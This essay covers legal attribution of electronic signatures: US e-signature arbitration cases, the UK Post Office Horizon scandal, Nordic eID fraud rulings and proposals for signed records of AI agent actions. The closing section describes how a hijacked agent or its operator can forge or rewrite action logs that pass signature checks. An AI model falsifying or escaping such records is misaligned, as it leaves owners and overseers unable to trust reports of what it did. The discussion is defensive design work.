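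Hecht reasoned that if nobody can create or change a record without secret credentials, a court can attribute the record to the one person who holds them. That inference holds only if nobody else used the credentials. One of the workers, Jimmy Allen, swore that he was "not computer savvy" and that an Aerotek assistant had signed all his paperwork while he sat beside her. The assistant didn't remember him, but she testified that she had helped applicants more than a hundred times and always asked for their consent at each step. The majority accepted this and added that Allen had meant to complete the application, which he could not have done without the agreement. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because if the assistant did the clicking, the log shows her actions in Allen's account, and his wish to get the job doesn't show that she told him what he was agreeing to.

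Justice Boyd (not the worker named in the case) dissented in *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd*. He called Aerotek's evidence "quite compelling", but said that a sworn denial is also evidence and that only the trial judge could choose between them. He relied on a 1931 case in which a notary testified that he had watched Mary Weaver sign a deed at her home, and she swore that he had never been there. The jury believed her, and the higher courts let the verdict stand. Justice Boyd also observed that only Marsh's word supported the claim that workers could not skip the agreement, since nobody from the company that wrote the software had testified.

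The majority was probably right about what happened. Most likely, at least three of the workers clicked through a series of forms late in a hiring process and forgot one, and people who sign without reading are generally bound anyway. But Boyd has the better argument about proof. A manager who has never read the code can report that she has seen no fault, but that doesn't show there isn't one. Section 9 contains no presumption in favour of the relying party, yet the majority's shift of the burden now works much like one in Texas. Hecht said it could be rebutted, because the workers could have investigated the system. A comment on the case in Texas Bar Today (2021) points out that this is harder for an average person who knows nothing about how such software works.

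### Texas employers after Aerotek

The burden shifts only after the employer proves its procedures. Walter Shattenkirk, the general manager of an AutoNation car dealership, sued the company, claiming it had fired him for reporting racist comments by other managers. AutoNation produced an arbitration agreement with a ticked box, a date and a time. Its human resources representative stated in an affidavit that Shattenkirk had entered a unique password and confirmed his acceptance with digits from his social security number.

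In August 2023, a Texas appeal court found AutoNation's evidence insufficient, although it looked similar to Aerotek's. Williamson and Horton (2023) explain in *Employee E-Signatures in Arbitration Agreements Under Scrutiny* that AutoNation hadn't shown what prevented other people from getting into the system, or that users had to complete every step before moving on. Shattenkirk's denial was also more detailed, saying that he had filled in several forms by hand, at a different location from the one AutoNation named, and that the representative who described the process had not been there. The court sent the case back for a hearing with live evidence because affidavits alone could not settle the question.

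Williamson and Horton, who write for employers, suggest that some companies may prefer to return to ink signatures, with someone from human resources watching. McCullagh and Caelli had wanted a witness at the signing for the same reason.

Specific denials have worked elsewhere too. In a federal case summarised in Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025), the employer had shown enough to attribute the signature to a worker, but she said the hiring manager had clicked through the documents for her. The court let her obtain evidence from the employer before it decided whether the agreement was valid. Allen had made almost the same claim about the Aerotek assistant, but it did not help him.

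### An unchanged password

*Williams Group Australia v Crocker and the (Non)Binding Nature of Electronic Signatures* (Skilbeck, 2017) describes a case in which someone used the supposed signer's account without his knowledge. The supposed signer, Crocker, was one of three directors of IDH, an Australian building company. In July 2012 Williams agreed to supply IDH with materials on credit. Williams received by fax a guarantee under which each director promised to pay IDH's debts personally. The guarantee bore the electronic signatures of all three directors, and IDH's administration manager had supposedly witnessed them.

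The directors had uploaded images of their signatures to HelloFax, an online service that let them add the images to documents. IDH gave each director an initial password, and Crocker never changed his. Someone who knew it, probably an IDH employee, used his account to sign the guarantee, but nobody established who. By May 2013 IDH owed more than A$880,000. It went into liquidation, and Williams tried to collect from Crocker.

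Williams had to prove that Crocker had signed or authorised the guarantee, but the courts found that he had given nobody permission to use his signature on contracts. Williams therefore argued that the unknown user had apparent authority, which required Crocker himself to have led Williams to believe that the user had permission. In 2016 the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that Crocker had made no such representation. He used HelloFax but had not set it up, and leaving a password unchanged communicated nothing to Williams. The court suggested that the result might have been different for IDH, which had chosen the system.

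Williams also argued that Crocker had ratified the guarantee, meaning that he had approved it afterwards. It claimed that closing his eyes to the obvious was enough for ratification. The court held that ratification requires full knowledge of all the material circumstances, which Crocker did not have.

Skilbeck thinks this is hard on Williams, which had accepted a similar guarantee by the same electronic means in 2010 and had little reason to be suspicious of this one. He suggests that careless omissions should sometimes create apparent authority, or that Parliament should put the burden of proof on the signer. Reversing the burden would help a supplier only when the signer can't show that somebody else used the account. Article 13 of the 1996 UNCITRAL Model Law, which Australia had rejected, might have helped Williams more, because its rule on messages from insiders seems to cover an IDH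 employee who had Crocker's password.

The result is still defensible. Williams was asking one man to pay a company's debt of A$880,000, and a phone call to him before Williams shipped on credit would have exposed the problem. HelloFax was also IDH's system, so Williams could not try to show, as Aerotek did, that only the account's owner could have signed.

### Post Office records blame branch managers

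The most damaging dispute over computer records was about an accounting system, not signatures. From 1999 the British Post Office installed the system, called Horizon and supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who managed many of these branches, regularly compared their cash and stock with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed £30,000 and the sub-postmaster could find only £25,000, the branch had a £5,000 shortfall. The Post Office generally demanded that sub-postmasters make up shortfalls, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

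A shortfall on the screen looks the same whether the manager stole the money, a clerk typed a wrong number or the software entered a transaction twice. The Post Office insisted that the software was reliable and denied for years that anyone outside a branch could change the branch's accounts, which left the manager and staff as the only suspects.

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the technical questions in *Bates v Post Office*, a claim brought jointly by about 550 sub-postmasters. He found that bugs and other defects in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He called the original version, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found that its replacement was slightly better but still had a significant number of defects, and that the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable.

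Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data in a branch's accounts without the manager's knowledge or consent. Even software without bugs can store a false record if someone with privileged access puts it there. In Aerotek, Marsh testified that her company could not alter a submitted form, but no one testified about what the software vendor could do.

The Ministry of Justice now says that hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters were convicted. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

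### England presumes that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption applies to the computer, not its user, but in practice the two are hard to separate. If a court accepts that Horizon's figures are right, the manager has to explain where the money went.

As Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been operating properly, or that any faults had not affected its output. In 1999, the year Horizon started to reach the branches, Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and the common-law presumption took its place.

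There was a case for repealing section 69, since proving that a computer works wastes time when nobody seriously doubts it, and nearly every prosecution now involves some computer record. The old certificates were not always worth much either. In a comment on *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on a journalist's blog called Post Office Scandal, an expert witness recalls a famous case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer. The witness thinks that simply restoring section 69 wouldn't work.

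It is also unclear how much damage the presumption itself did. The blog's author knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted it, but it may still have had an effect, since a prosecutor who can take a computer's reliability for granted has no need to mention the rule. Repeal alone would not have revealed Horizon's faults, because someone with access to the system would still have had to disclose them.

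The Ministry of Justice's consultation on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, opened in January 2025 and has closed. Probable Futures, a research project that responded, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. Police and prosecutors now use AI systems that output probabilities, for example to identify suspects, and such a system can work correctly and still give a wrong answer.

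In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 and then withdrew the amendment. On 10 March she proposed a different version that would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard records that she withdrew this one too, after the minister, Baroness Levitt, had met its supporters. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, got the impression that the minister wanted to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He called it an "absurdity" that this would leave the presumption in place, and asked whether the government would also change the rules for civil cases.

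The bill has since passed without the amendment, as the UK's Victims and Courts Act 2026, so reform depends on new court rules or another bill. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, has also said work is under way. Some other countries have no such rule. According to a letter from Levitt that Arbuthnot read out in part, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

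### The cost of looking inside

Changing the presumption would help a defendant much less if she still couldn't examine the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the computer. Baroness Kidron asked the minister in March how the victim of a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

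The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, represented himself and lost in 2007. The court also ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt. Seema Misra, another sub-postmaster, had a computer expert at her criminal trial in 2010, but the Post Office did not tell the defence about an accounting bug that Fujitsu had recently found. She went to prison. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters had neither the IT knowledge nor the forensic accounting skills to find such faults.

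The group succeeded because, unlike Castleton and Misra, it had an outside investor to pay for the case and an expert who could study Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, but costs took about £46 million. That left roughly £12 million for about 550 people, an average of some £21,000 each. According to Lord Beamish in Hansard, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

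The kind of forensic examination Hecht advised for the Aerotek workers might make sense in a lawsuit about a large loan, or for 550 people who can share the bill. It makes little sense for four dismissed workers who only want a judge rather than an arbitrator to hear their claim. If the law requires technical evidence to challenge a company's log, whether anyone tests the log will often depend on the size of the claim.

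Courts can lower that cost by first asking more of the side that controls the system. An earlier Lords amendment, reproduced on the Post Office Scandal blog, listed what a judge might consider, including measures against unauthorised access, how the operator monitors and fixes errors, and any independent audits. An operator could gather much of this once and use it in every case. The expert who commented on the blog warns that disclosure still gives a well-funded party many chances to delay and run up costs, and that defendants on legal aid struggle to find experts. The expert thinks judges need their own technical help, because the present rules largely leave each side to bring its own expert, and one side often can't.

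## Courts decide who pays when someone else uses the key, 2019–2026

Hardly anyone in the American and Australian cases had a cryptographic credential of their own. In Norway, Denmark and Estonia, ordinary people routinely sign loans with an electronic ID (eID), which they also use to log in and pay. These countries have come closest to the future Utah's drafters expected, and their courts regularly hear cases about technically valid signatures made by someone other than the eID's holder.

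Norway's financial industry developed BankID, the country's main eID. People also use it to file taxes, apply to university and book medical appointments, so it is hard to live without. In the version used in the leading court case, the holder signs by entering a national identity number, a password and a one-time code from a small device called a code chip. Each code works for about a minute, and three wrong passwords block access. Kalamees notes that signing a loan with BankID takes no more codes than logging in, whereas Estonians enter one PIN to log in and a second, longer one to sign. Estonia's roughly 1.4 million people make 3 million electronic signatures a month.

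Using someone else's key takes both the code chip and the password. A burglar might find only the chip and a hacker might learn only the password, but a husband or girlfriend can often get both.

### Fifty-four Norwegian judgments

Until 2023, a Norwegian could lose much more if a thief used her BankID to borrow in her name than if he used it to empty her account. The bank normally bore the loss from an unauthorised payment, and a grossly negligent customer paid at most NOK 12,000 (about €1,000). A forged signature didn't bind her to a loan, but the lender could sue her for damages, with no fixed limit, if she had been even ordinarily negligent.

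In a talk on who bears the loss when BankID is misused (*Ansvarsfordeling etter misbruk av BankID*), Kjørven (2021) reviewed 54 judgments from Norway's lower courts. The courts held the victim liable in 47 of them and reduced the damages in only five of those. In 30 cases the victim also had to pay legal costs. Of the 17 victims without a lawyer, 16 lost. Victims with a lawyer did only slightly better, losing 31 of 37 cases. The fraudster was the victim's spouse or partner in 22 cases and was unknown in 13.

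Some courts demanded a great deal of care. They treated writing down the password as negligent even when the holder was 93 and had Alzheimer's disease. They found another holder careless because she had used her BankID on the sofa next to her partner. One court reasoned that a wife must not have been careful enough with her password because her husband had learned it. On that reasoning, a lender can prove the victim's negligence just by showing that the password was stolen.

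Most of the 54 judgments were unpublished, so they may not be representative even of the cases that went to trial. They also exclude victims who paid without contesting the debt and lenders who wrote it off. Kjørven suspected there were many more cases. Danish figures suggest that lawsuits give a distorted picture of who usually pays. Denmark's crime prevention council, DKR, cites a 2019 study in which businesses bore 91% of annual losses from identity misuse and victims bore 9%.

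### A code chip in a drawer

The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2020-2021-A* (2020) concerned a man who ran several snack bars. He kept his code chip at work, in a bag in a drawer inside a cupboard. In March 2017, while he was on holiday, an acquaintance and the acquaintance's wife used his BankID to borrow NOK 100,995 from Easybank, where he wasn't a customer. The bank approved the loan the same day without contacting him in any other way. It paid the money into an account the couple had opened in his name, and they immediately transferred it elsewhere. A criminal court convicted them of fraud, and Easybank sued the man.

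Nobody could explain how the couple had learned his password. The appeal court had relied on a log that seemed to show no use of the BankID between July 2016 and the fraud. It thought thieves were unlikely to spy on someone typing a password and then wait seven months, and concluded that he had probably written the password down near the chip or chosen one that was easy to guess. The Supreme Court received a fuller log, which showed that he might have used his BankID until shortly before the fraud, so the appeal court's inference no longer had a basis. The couple could have attached a keylogger, a cheap device that records what someone types and is hard to trace afterwards. The lender had the burden of proof, so it lost the argument about the password.

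The chip was a closer question. The Supreme Court of Norway thought the man should have locked it up or taken it on holiday, but didn't make him pay. Easybank, a professional lender, had deliberately relied on BankID alone for a large loan to a stranger. Further checks, such as a message to the man's officially registered phone number or address, would very likely have prevented the fraud. His carelessness was too slight, compared with the risk Easybank took, to make him liable. The court added that leaving a chip at home would be negligent only in special cases.

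According to Kalamees, many people saw the ruling as a correction to the lower courts, but it was expensive to obtain. The court ordered the lender to pay the man and the Norwegian Consumer Council, which had supported him, about NOK 1.25 million in costs, more than twelve times the loan. If the man had lost, he might have had to pay the lender's costs.

### A caller from the bank and a partner at home

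In May 2020 a man called a woman in her seventies, claimed to work for her bank, and asked whether she had applied for a loan. When she said no, he passed her to a supposed colleague, who offered to delete the application. Within 16 minutes she had given her code nine times, along with her password, and the fraudsters had sent four payments from her account. The bank stopped part of the money, leaving a loss of NOK 153,240.

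In *HR-2022-1752-A* (2022), the Supreme Court of Norway decided how to split a loss between a bank and a customer who had read out her codes to someone she thought was from the bank. Her contract told her not to reveal the codes to anyone, including the bank and the police. The bank wanted her to bear the whole loss because she had read them out deliberately. It argued that if customers had to know the rule before they could break it intentionally, the law would encourage them not to read their contracts. The court held that an intentional breach required her to know that she was breaking her obligations, because the payment rules reserved unlimited liability for very blameworthy conduct. She hadn't known that she couldn't give the bank her codes. Both sides accepted that she had been at least grossly negligent, so she paid NOK 12,000 and the bank bore NOK 141,240.

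The ruling fits how people read contracts. In a similar dispute, most members of Finansklagenemnda, Norway's financial complaints board, thought it unrealistic to expect consumers to remember this clause during an unexpected call from someone claiming to be from the bank. But the woman was also lucky that the fraudsters made payments. If they had borrowed the same amount in her name, the NOK 12,000 limit would not have applied, and she might have owed the lender all of it.

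On 17 June 2026, the Supreme Court of Norway ordered a man to compensate the lender Entercard in full for consumer loans his partner had taken out in his name. According to the court's summary, *Liability for misuse of BankID* (2026), he had knowingly given her his code device, password and identity number. He knew that she had money troubles and a gambling problem, but for a long time he didn't check his own finances. The court found that he had been at least grossly negligent. It didn't decide whether the loan agreements bound him, because he was liable for damages anyway.

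Unlike the snack-bar owner, he had handed over everything his partner needed, and unlike the woman on the telephone, he knew who had it and why his partner might misuse it. The lenders also differed, since Easybank had relied on BankID alone while Entercard had made the checks that were usual at the time. No statutory limit protected him. The woman's case came under the payment rules, and the new limit for loans, which took effect in 2023, didn't cover his older agreements.

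The judges also refused to reduce the damages for hardship, although they accepted that the debt was a heavy burden. They cited deterrence and the need to maintain trust in eIDs. Easybank had argued similarly in 2020 that society depends on BankID and that its holders must therefore meet a strict standard of care. The argument is fairly strong against someone who gives all his credentials to a gambler, because he could easily have refused or changed his password later. It is much weaker against a professional fraudster's victim, because she doesn't realise she has a choice.

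The 2020 ruling also gave lenders an incentive to check more than BankID. A norm from Finans Norge, the financial industry's association, requires banks to compare loan applications with sources such as tax records and the debt register. Under the 2026 ruling, a lender that takes such precautions has a better chance of recovering its whole loss from a careless BankID holder. But tax records confirm only that the named person can afford the loan, so a partner who applies in that person's name will pass that check.

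### Does lending an eID create a contract?

In January 2019 Denmark's Supreme Court answered the question that Norway's highest court avoided. It held that two people were contractually bound by loans that others had signed using their NemID, the national eID of the time, Oxford Law Blogs reports. Both had handed over their NemID details, one to someone he owed money for drugs and the other to a stranger in a scheme for "getting money out of an account".

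Under the court's ruling, a judge deciding whether a valid NemID signature made by someone else binds the holder has to consider how that person got the credentials, whether the holder knew, and whether the holder did what was possible to prevent misuse, such as blocking the NemID quickly.

In February 2021 the Supreme Court of Denmark (2021) applied this test to a woman whose partner had borrowed from two banks in her name. Her username and password were stored on the family's tablet. He took her key card, a card of one-time codes, from her purse and photographed it. He deleted the lenders' messages from her digital mailbox and switched off its alerts. He changed her registered bank account to his own before each payout and back again afterwards. The banks argued that she should have noticed that she was running out of codes too soon and that she had been unable to open the family's letterbox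 for over a year. The court held that she owed nothing, in contract or in damages.

The woman in the Danish case had testified, in a record published by the Danish Courts, that she didn't suspect her partner of gambling. The Norwegian man knew about his partner's gambling and had given her the credentials, which helps reconcile the two results. The Danish case also shows the limits of extra checks, since a partner who can delete a lender's messages can also hide its warnings. Letters may be no safer. In the Easybank case, the Supreme Court of Norway noted that someone had broken into the man's letterbox and that a search of the couple's home turned up his unopened post.

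In November 2021, the Supreme Court of Denmark (2021) ruled that a couple were not bound by a contract for a DKK 62,000 loan that someone had taken out using their NemID details. The day before the loan, they had texted the details to a man posing as a police officer, who claimed to be investigating an attack on the woman's Instagram account. She had wondered what her NemID had to do with Instagram. The couple didn't block their NemIDs until three weeks after the loan, but the delay didn't count against them because the loan already existed when they became suspicious. The court didn't decide whether they owed damages.

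A test with so many factors is hard to apply consistently. In an answer published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, the justice ministry described a case in which a court held a person to a loan because they had kept a NemID password and key card in a flat that someone else could enter. Norway's highest court, by contrast, would rarely consider it careless to keep a code chip at home. In a 2022 answer, also published by Folketinget, the Danish minister defended the rules as a fair balance between victims and lenders acting in good faith.

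In December 2021, Sweden's Supreme Court went further than Denmark's. *Misuse of Electronic Identification (eID)* (Kjørven and Christoffersen, 2025) describes a man who gave his partner his eID so she could pay the household's bills. She used it to borrow about SEK 18,000 without telling him. The court held that he had authorised her, since a lender could expect someone in her position to take out a small loan. It said a lender would have less reason to expect this with a large or complicated loan, and that credentials obtained by threats or deception would create no authority.

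The Swedish reasoning is convincing about the bills but less so about the loan. The lender saw a signature in the man's name and didn't know that he had a partner, so it can hardly have relied on her apparent role in the household. Most Norwegian scholars reject such authority unless the holder agreed to the particular transaction. They point out that Norwegian criminal law treats the misuse as identity theft, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as authorised.

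### Proving that you didn't sign

Danish and Norwegian courts could consider the holder's conduct because everyone accepted that somebody else had signed. In Estonia, a court may never reach that question. Kalamees describes a 2019 case in which a consumer said that somebody else had used the consumer's eID to buy something on credit. The Estonian Supreme Court held that courts should assume the cardholder made any signature that used the ID card and its PINs. To escape the contract, the cardholder has to prove both that somebody else signed and that they did so against the cardholder's will.

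Suppose Alice's brother admits taking out a loan with her card. That proves the first point, but the lender can reply that she lent him the card. To prove the second, she needs evidence that she didn't, and any conversation about it probably took place at home, where nobody recorded it. Sein, Kalamees and Värv (2025) criticise the Estonian courts for requiring victims to prove a negative and call for a lighter burden in *Current problems related to consumer credit agreements*.

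The rule guards against collusion. If a brother's confession were enough to free the key's owner from the debt, the two could borrow money, spend it together and blame the brother once he had nothing left to seize. But a weaker presumption, like Germany's, could also deter invented stories. Kalamees thinks a presumption need not be a great burden if a police report and a fairly coherent account can overturn it.

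Alice may have to pay even with proof that her brother committed a crime. *Misuse of Electronic Signatures and eID Owner Liability* (2025) finds that in both Estonia and Norway, criminal courts tend to order the person who misused the eID to pay, while civil courts often hold its owner liable. A lender can therefore pursue whichever of them has more money, probably Alice.

Victims in Norway have had trouble with evidence as well. When Kjørven spoke in 2021, the complaints board would not hear disputes about loans like these, and victims relied heavily on the police to investigate. In one case, Norway's privacy appeals board ruled that a victim couldn't take over the investigation after the police decided to stop.

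### Norway limits what the holder can lose

Norway's Financial Contracts Act of 2020, in force since 2023, extended the approach of the EU's payment rules to signatures on loans and other financial services. Section 3-20 limits the damages that a lender can claim from the holder of a misused eID. A holder who did nothing wrong owes nothing. Otherwise, the maximum is ordinarily NOK 450, rising to NOK 12,000 if the holder's gross negligence caused the loss.

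The holder can still owe the whole loss after an intentional breach. The government's original wording covered any deliberate breach, even by a holder who had misunderstood her duties. Parliament added the condition that she must have understood that the breach could create an imminent danger of misuse. The members of parliament behind the change gave the example of someone who lets a person helping her pay bills see her password, and who has not necessarily acted with intent in this sense.

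The man in the 2026 case might have owed only NOK 12,000 under the new Act. But because he knew about his partner's gambling, a court might have found that he must have understood the danger. Kjørven lists harder cases that the Act leaves unsettled, such as when a holder gives up a BankID to pay a drug debt or to satisfy a violent partner.

The Act also changed the rules of proof. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2017, lower courts had generally expected the holder to prove that someone else had used the eID, if the technology had worked properly. Section 3-6 applies the EU's rule on payment records to signatures, so the use of the signature data no longer proves by itself that the holder agreed to the contract or was grossly negligent. To prove that a consumer consented or intentionally broke her duties, the lender must meet a standard higher than the balance of probabilities. If a judge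 thinks it only slightly more likely than not that Alice signed, the lender loses. In May 2025, Kalamees knew of no judgment applying this provision.

Suppose someone borrows NOK 100,000 with Alice's eID. The table, based mainly on Kalamees's analysis, shows what she would probably owe in each country. Several of the Estonian results are predictions because the courts there have not yet decided such cases.

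| What happened | Norway, since 2023 | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| A thief got her credentials without any carelessness on her part | Nothing | The whole loan, unless she proves that someone else signed against her will |
| A caller tricked her into giving her codes | At most NOK 12,000 | Possibly the whole loan, even if she proves the fraud |
| She lent her eID to her brother to pay bills, and he borrowed | At most NOK 12,000 | Probably the whole loan |
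| She knew that her brother was borrowing and let him | Probably the whole loan | The whole loan |

The Norwegian column depends on whether lending an eID to a partner counts as permission to borrow, which the court left open in June 2026. Section 3-20 limits damages, but a loan that Alice authorised is a debt under a contract. If Norwegian courts followed the Swedish ruling and treated lending the eID as permission, a lender could claim repayment and try to avoid the cap. The question therefore matters more for new loans than it did for the old ones.

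### A company director without knowing it

The caps apply only to financial services, but people can also use a BankID to set up and run companies. Kjørven and Christoffersen explain that someone with a stolen BankID can register a Norwegian limited company within hours and make the victim its director. Criminals use such companies for tax fraud and money laundering, with the victim as a front. The business register has no duty to check that the person named in an electronic signature made it.

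Criminals can also take over an existing company. In one Norwegian case, they misused the real directors' BankIDs to stop a planned dissolution, install a front person as chair and chief executive, and redirect the company's post. They then took out credit and bought luxury goods in the company's name.

A forged acceptance doesn't legally make anyone a director, but the public register still shows the victim as one, and other people may rely on it. She can resign, but that removes her name only from that point on. She generally needs a criminal conviction or court ruling to have the original entry corrected, because her own report of the misuse isn't sufficient proof. Without one, she may get a note on the entry or have to ask a court for an interim order. Under a law in force since 1 January 2026, the register must notify outgoing directors and managers of changes. This should help when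 a thief hijacks an existing company, but not when a thief names someone as the first director of a new one, because she isn't an outgoing director.

The possible losses are also much larger. Credit checks limit what a thief can borrow in Alice's own name, but a company of which she is supposedly the director may run up debts of tens or hundreds of millions of kroner. If she had been careless with her BankID, the company's creditors could try to sue her for damages under the same general rules as Easybank. Kjørven and Christoffersen argue that such claims should usually fail, because the connection between a badly guarded password and a company's debts is too remote and the sums would be far out of proportion to the mistake. Norwegian courts have not yet settled this.

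## Engineers build signed records of what AI agents do, 2024–2026

A BankID signature names a person, even if someone else made it, but an AI agent often has no credential of its own. OAuth is the usual method of letting an app into someone's account. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the relevant standards, explains that when developers apply OAuth to agents without changing it, an agent either reuses its user's access token, so that a shop can't tell the agent's orders from the user's, or gets a permanent key with far more access than the task needs. Since 2024 engineers have proposed signed records of which agent acted, what it did and what its principal allowed.

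### Giving each agent an ID

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an early design that gives an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID combines a unique string with attributes such as the company that runs the system, its safety certificates and any past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance history. Identifying only the model would not be enough, because an attacker may have hijacked one session and not another. If an instance creates others, linking their IDs to the original could help an investigator trace a large influence campaign to one user's instruction.

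A shop that receives an ID can trust it only if nobody altered it on the way, the supposed author created it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the shop trusts the author. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and the author's signature exposes a forged ID. Neither stops an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, so the system must also bind the ID to each message the agent sends. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

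Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs.

### China's identity layer

Chinese state bodies have since built a national system that hides an agent's principal from the businesses the agent deals with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, written by the system's architect and staff of the institutions involved, describes how it works. Suppose Alice, who lives in China, wants to register her shopping agent. She first proves her identity, partly with a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a government body attached to the economic planning agency, a reference number but not her name. The Center then issues a credential that links Alice's pseudonymous account to the agent's public key.

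The ministry therefore knows who Alice is but not which agents she has. The Center has that information but doesn't know her name. When one of her agents calls a shop that requires identification, it presents a new proof that it belongs to a verified person, and the shop keeps the proof.

If the agent cheats the shop, the shop can't find out who Alice is. To identify her, a legal authority has to order the Center to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to match it to a name. According to the paper, this separation is institutional, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. Each agency logs only its own step, and neither informs Alice.

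According to the paper, a signed interaction gives the other party "non-repudiable evidence" that a particular agent performed a particular action. This claim is too strong for agents that create sub-agents, because sub-agents can share their parent's key. Their signatures are then indistinguishable, and the evidence identifies only the group. Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. The paper predicts that criminals will pay or coerce real people into registering agents for them, much as criminals in Norway have used stolen BankIDs to set up companies with innocent directors.

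### Signing what the agent may do

An ID doesn't show whether Alice permitted an order. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the necessary permission. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with three tokens. The first identifies the user and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that links the other two and lists the agent's permissions and limits.

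Alice might currently book a flight by pasting her card number into a chat and asking the AI agent to stay within her budget. With a delegation token, she could restrict the agent to certain booking sites and set a spending limit that the sites enforce.

The tokens can also describe an agent's limits to a service. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent reads only text, but the portal treats it as able to use a specialist's video assessment too. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat that it did not use all the available information. If the credential had described the agent's limits, the portal could have routed the video to a person for review.

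Agents can also pass work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require a service to check each handoff and would not let any handoff widen the permissions. If Alice allows her shopping agent to spend $30, it could allow a checkout agent to spend $20, but the shop would have to reject a token that allowed the checkout agent to spend $50.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies signed permissions to purchases. In the original version, a user who is present signs a cart mandate that lists the exact goods and price. A user who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as "a shirt for less than $30". A separate payment mandate shows the card network or bank that an agent was involved.

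A cart mandate is better evidence than an intent mandate because it covers a single purchase and leaves the agent nothing to decide. The user in the unwanted shirt case had asked the agent to look, not to buy, so she would presumably have signed neither mandate. A retailer that required mandates could have refused the order.

### Who signs the receipt

A signed mandate doesn't show what the agent later bought. Commercial monitoring tools record purchases from inside the agent's software or the systems of whoever runs the agent (the operator). Figuera objects that when an agent is faulty or hijacked, the code at fault also writes the log. The operator can also rewrite the log before the owner sees it.

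A signature makes changes to a receipt detectable, but the receipt's value as evidence depends on who signed it. Figuera surveys several designs. In Agent Passport System, the agent signs its own receipts, while in Agent Receipts, the agent's platform signs them. Pipelock and several similar products send the agent's traffic through a gateway that the operator controls, and the gateway signs a record of what passes through. In Sello, Figuera's own protocol, the service that receives the agent's request signs the receipt.

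| Who signs | Who could sign a false receipt | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A faulty or hijacked agent, or anyone who controls its software | Any action the agent doesn't record |
| The agent's platform | The platform | Anything the platform leaves out, or that the agent does elsewhere |
| A gateway run by the operator | The operator | Anything the operator leaves out, or that bypasses the gateway |
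| The service that received the action | The service, alone or with the operator | Any action for which no service issues a receipt |

Keeping the signing key away from an agent helps protect the records if the agent is hijacked. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for communication between agents in which a protected layer of software, the kernel, holds the key and makes every signature. According to its designers, a valid signature shows that "the named agent did perform the recorded action", and the agent can't repudiate an entry "without claiming that the kernel was compromised". But whoever runs the agent may also control the kernel, and may have a reason to compromise it.

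*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls the software running an agent can produce false records that pass every signature check. The paper proposes having a security chip in the machine sign a measurement that includes the recorded outcome, along with a random number from the verifier, so that nobody can pass off an old measurement as new. The author's end-to-end test of this arrangement exposed a gap in how Project Veraison, open-source software for checking evidence from such chips, handled the random number.

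*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the records of its own agents, but explains that signing "does not prove the action happened". A signature shows only that the organisation vouched for the record. It is still useful in a dispute, because a company that has signed one account will find it awkward to present a different one later.

### Receipts from the shop

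Under Sello, Alice's agent carries a signed access token that contains her public encryption key. When the agent orders a shirt, the shop processes the order and writes a receipt. The shop encrypts the receipt so that only Alice can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log. The log is append-only, and independent witnesses countersign its state, so the log's operator can't quietly rewrite old entries. Alice later searches the log for receipts that match her token. The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt because they don't have the shop's signing key.

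The log also records when it received each receipt, and a thief with the shop's key can't backdate that time. Sello rejects any receipt that reached the log after the shop revoked the key, but forgeries that arrived earlier still pass, as they do with ordinary certificates.

In a dispute over an unwanted shirt, the shop itself could lie to keep the sale. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real purchase should also produce a receipt from the payment company. This helps only if the services are independent and all of them issue receipts. An agent that deletes files on Alice's own computer may not contact any outside service.

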